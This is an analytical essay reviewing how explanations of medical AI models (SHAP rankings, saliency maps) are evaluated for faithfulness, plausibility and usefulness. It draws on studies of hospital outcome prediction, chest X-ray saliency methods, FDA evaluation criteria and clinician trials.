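*Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning* (Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur, 2026) describes models that predict how much patients with acute infectious diseases will improve by discharge. Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur used the records of 5,066 patients at a Mongolian hospital, training the models on patients from 2022 and 2023 and testing them on 1,612 patients from 2024. The patient's condition on admission had the highest mean absolute SHAP value in every bootstrap sample. They call this result "clinically intuitive" and take it as a sign that the model agrees with medical reasoning.

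But admission condition is part of the outcome. Doctors graded each patient from 1 (mild) to 4 (critical) on admission and again at discharge, and the recovery level is the difference between the two grades. A patient admitted at grade 2 can improve by one level at most, and a patient admitted at grade 4 by three. Even if the discharge grade *D* had nothing to do with the admission grade *A*, the improvement *A* − *D* would still depend on *A*. If the two grades were independent and equally variable, the correlation would be

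$$\operatorname{corr}(A,\,A-D)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(A)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(A)\cdot 2\operatorname{Var}(A)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\approx 0.71$$

Almost any model would therefore rank admission condition first, in every resample, whatever the disease. (The paper gives the formula as discharge minus admission, which on this scale would count getting worse as improvement. That is presumably a slip, and the dependence on *A* is equally strong either way.)

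The predictions were poor. A boosted-tree model predicted the exact recovery level for 54.6% of the 2024 patients, while predicting level 2 for everyone would have been right for 62.9%. Part of the shortfall arose because the model was trained to give rare levels more weight. A simpler model, which predicted only whether a patient would improve, had an AUC of 0.512. That figure is very uncertain because only about ten of the 2024 patients failed to improve.

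Month of admission and age came next in the SHAP ranking, and both are sensible predictors for infections. Yet when Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur shuffled these values among patients, the predictions improved, giving both features negative importance scores. The model apparently relied on month and age in a way that did not help its predictions. The researchers acknowledge the conflict and suggest correlated features or an unstable model as the cause. They also report a correlation of 0.991 between the SHAP rankings for the training patients and the 2024 patients. If both rankings came from the same trained model, as seems likely, this mostly shows that the model had not changed. They say clearly that the model is not ready for clinical use.

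### Why medical sense is weak evidence

A model can rely on a clinically relevant feature but use it incorrectly. Global rankings based on absolute values omit the direction of each feature's effect, so a doctor who sees lactate ranked first might approve a sepsis model in which high lactate lowers the predicted risk. Plotting the direction of the effect would reveal this error, but not the error in a model whose predicted risk rises with lactate up to 4 mmol/L and then stays flat when it should keep rising.

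If the model is bad, a faithful explanation should look wrong. Take an explainer that always describes the model correctly and another that prints the textbook answer without consulting the model:

| | Faithful explainer | Textbook explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Model that uses lactate | "Lactate" (plausible) | "Lactate" (plausible) |
| Model that uses the patient's identification number | "Identification number" (implausible) | "Lactate" (plausible) |

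Clinicians who rated these explanations would prefer the textbook explainer, which hides the fault. Their judgement is useful only for the faithful explainer, where an odd explanation is a warning about the model. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) treats faithfulness as a prerequisite, after which users can look for errors by judging how plausible the explanation is.

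Researchers also choose which explanations to publish. Suppose an explainer has a 30% chance of putting an expected feature first, whatever the model does. If a researcher tries five such explainers and their results are independent, the chance that at least one puts that feature first is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Developers have a reason to look for that result, because the radiologists surveyed in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defined explainability partly as a model's ability to focus on clinically relevant features.

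*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) builds medical plausibility into the calculation of attributions. Its explainer, which is related to SHAP and also scores pairs of features, fits a regression to the predictions of a model that recommends insulin doses. The researchers added penalties for explanations that conflict with medical rules, and adjusted the rules until a panel of three experts was satisfied. Endocrinologists then compared the original and final explanations of 40 cases without knowing which was which, and judged that the final ones agreed better with medical knowledge.

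The penalties were designed to produce that improvement, but they may also have made the explanations less faithful to the model. If the dosing model broke a medical rule, for example by recommending more insulin as blood glucose fell, the penalties would tend to hide this in the explanation, and a doctor would lose the warning when the model was dangerous.

### Eight kinds of saliency map

A chest X-ray study shows how much these properties can differ. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on networks trained to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung) in 10,675 images and pneumonia in 14,863. Both image sets came with the diseased areas marked.

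The localisation test compared each map with the marked area using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the map covers the diseased pixels and few others. The other tests compared the network's maps with those from the same network with its weights replaced by random numbers, a second network of the same design trained from a different random start (repeatability), and a trained network of another design (reproducibility). These tests used a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images.

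XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image, had the best localisation and repeatability on both datasets but failed the random-weights test on both.

| Test | Property | XRAI: pneumothorax, pneumonia | Grad-CAM: pneumothorax, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better localisation than an average mask | Plausibility | Pass, pass | Fail, fail |
| Map changes enough with random weights | Dependence on the model | Fail, fail | Pass, pass |
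| Repeatability above 0.5 | Stability across random starts | Pass, pass | Fail, pass |
| Reproducibility above 0.5 | Stability across network designs | Fail, pass | Fail, pass |

A researcher who checked only whether maps were stable and made medical sense would have chosen XRAI, even though its maps seem to depend too little on the network. Two XRAI maps of the same X-ray probably share many outlines whatever the network's weights are, which would keep the maps similar. But Arun and colleagues go too far in describing them as invariant to what the network had learnt, because XRAI's localisation was significantly better with trained weights than with random ones.

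The average mask in the first test is the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation images, so it is the same for every patient and involves no network. For pneumonia it scored 0.465, better than every method except XRAI, which scored 0.519. For pneumothorax it scored 0.142 against XRAI's 0.224, and none of the other seven methods did significantly better than the mask. It would also be perfectly repeatable. A fixed picture of where disease usually occurs can therefore look both stable and fairly plausible.

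Networks trained specifically to find the diseased area did better than all eight methods, scoring 0.404 for pneumothorax and 0.596 for pneumonia. Arun and colleagues recommend such networks for locating disease, which is good advice, but explaining a diagnosis is a different task. They also point out that a chest drain can indicate a pneumothorax while lying mostly outside the marked area. A map that correctly showed a network relying on the drain would get a low localisation score.

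The repeatability scores also need careful interpretation. XRAI scored 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia, while SmoothGrad scored lowest, at 0.176 and 0.270. The pass mark of 0.5 is just the midpoint of the scale, and Arun and colleagues accept that two separately trained networks need not have the same explanations.

### Maps compared with radiologists

In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions often diagnosed from chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, the saliency maps were consistently worse than the radiologists at locating the disease. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that the researchers concluded the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

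This result concerns plausibility, which is how well a map agrees with clinicians' judgement. When a map misses the place a radiologist would mark, the explanation may be wrong about how the network works, or the network may have based its diagnosis on something else in the image. The comparison cannot distinguish between these causes, but it does show that doctors cannot treat the highlighted area as the location of the disease.

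Newer studies have found similar gaps. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) compared maps with the expectations of seven radiologists by scoring how much of a map's weight falls inside the marked area. The maps scored between 0.05 and 0.41, while the radiologists' agreement with reference masks was 0.47 to 0.97. Five of the seven radiologists fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

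*Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* trained each of three chest X-ray models five times, changing only the random starting weights. The overlap between the saliency maps and the areas experts marked varied substantially from run to run. One trained network's plausibility score may therefore be a poor guide to another's, even if both networks have the same design and data.

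*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* extended the repeatability test to glaucoma. For each of seven methods, it compared maps between networks trained on different folds. The median correlations were mostly between 0 and 0.25 for two of the four network designs, and higher for the other two. These correlations measure how stable the maps are, so they don't show whether the maps are plausible to clinicians.

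### The FDA researchers' four criteria

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring these properties separately. All four work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They suggest that each explanation method come with a card that describes its purpose, intended users and known failures, and reports its scores on four criteria. They use "consistency" to mean stability when the input changes, and "fidelity" to mean faithfulness.

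The researchers tried the first three criteria on 150 simulated mammograms, half of them with a lesion. Because the images were simulated, they knew exactly where each lesion was. They trained a detector on lesions with a radius of 7 mm and tested it on 5 mm lesions so that it would make some mistakes. They then compared heat maps from Eigen-CAM, which shows the main pattern in the network's internal grids, and Ablation-CAM, which removes parts of the network to see how much each contributes to the prediction.

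| Criterion | Test in the case study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Change the X-ray dose or rotate the image | Maps changed notably while the detector's accuracy stayed stable |
| Plausibility | Compare the map with the known position of the lesion | Ablation-CAM better |
| Fidelity | Randomise the weights, or mask the most highlighted area | Ablation-CAM better |
| Usefulness | None, since it requires a study with clinicians | – |

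The consistency test varies the image and keeps the detector fixed. This is relevant to hospitals, where dose and positioning differ between patients, although one example uses a large rotation of 50 degrees. The test does not measure how the maps would differ if the manufacturer retrained the detector on other patients or from another random start, which is closer to what Elangovan and Ting varied.

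One part of Lago and colleagues' fidelity test is questionable. In the two examples they show, masking the most highlighted area did not change the detector's prediction. They assign higher fidelity to the example in which the heat map changed a lot. In a deletion test, both examples would count against the map, because masking the area it marked as most important had no effect on the prediction.

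Lago and colleagues recommend testing consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and running a study with clinicians only for methods that pass all three. This order saves doctors' time, but it could rule out a faithful map before anyone measured its fidelity. For example, they describe a flawed classifier that relies on patient information in the background of the image. A faithful map would highlight that information and score badly on plausibility. Testing fidelity first would avoid this problem, and a low plausibility score would then count against the classifier instead of the map. Lago and colleagues leave the pass marks for each test to the individual application.

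### Whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model

Testing whether attributions are useful to clinicians requires an experiment with people. In a randomised study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each participant saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a standard model and some with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants also saw heat maps.

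| What the clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even 7.2 points would be less than two thirds of the loss.

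These maps failed even though they showed evidence of the model's bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. To use this evidence, a clinician had to notice that the map was implausible, work out that bone can reveal age, and then discount the prediction. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

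Later studies give little reason to expect much more from heat maps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not statistically significant, and some of it could have come from looking at the scan again, since the surgeons always saw the maps last.

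*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom considered it important that AI explain a diagnosis. Half trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation types tested, which shows that physicians can want an explanation without being able to use it to catch an error. That rate alone doesn't show whether the explanations raised or lowered their trust.

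Clinicians can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In the insulin study, both junior and senior clinicians became more confident with the explained recommendations. The junior clinicians also chose doses more accurately, but the senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed.

To help doctors catch an AI's mistakes, an explanation has to overcome their strong tendency to follow the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians struggled to learn that an AI's classification of patients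 was wrong even when they saw how the patients responded to treatment. Neither study tested explanations, but if patients' results don't easily correct a doctor's trust in a prediction, highlighting part of an X-ray probably won't either.

### Explaining one decision or auditing a model

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case against relying on explanations of individual decisions in health care. They argued that a heat map shows where a network responded but not what it responded to, so the doctor has to infer the reason. If the map covers the part of the lung where the doctor sees pneumonia, the doctor is likely to assume that the network used signs of pneumonia too. They also noted that nothing guarantees the explanations are accurate. They recommended validating the model thoroughly instead, but accepted that explanations can help developers and auditors find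 faults in a system.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues in reply that explanations computed after training can help users tell right predictions from wrong ones in individual cases, even though it concedes that they may not reliably reveal a model's reliance on spurious patterns. Its main evidence is a study by Senoner and colleagues, in which experts who saw saliency masks were more likely to follow accurate predictions and to overrule wrong ones. It adds that human explanations are often biased too. That is true, but a doctor can question a colleague about a doubtful reason, which is not possible with a heat map.

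Senoner's and Jabbour's findings may both be right. When a model makes an isolated mistake, its map may point to a spot where an expert can see within seconds that nothing is wrong. In Jabbour's study, the fault was a general rule about age, which doctors would have had to infer from a few images. Even the defence calls for more research on when explanations improve the joint performance of doctors and AI. The most useful trial for a hospital would include both kinds of error and vary only whether clinicians see the explanation.

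Auditors have an easier task because they can look at hundreds of maps and then test their suspicions. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a claim about the model, try to falsify it, and revise it during development. An auditor of Jabbour's biased model might notice highlighted bones in many X-rays and suspect that the model was using age. Even if the maps were vague, the auditor could confirm or refute this by comparing the model's predictions for patients with similar lungs who were just under and just over 80. DeGrave and colleagues similarly used explanations to trace a fall in accuracy at new hospitals to shortcuts.

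An implausible attribution map is much more useful to an auditor than a plausible one, because it suggests a fault to test. If every map is plausible, the model may be sound, or it may rely on something the maps cannot show, such as the overall sharpness of the image.
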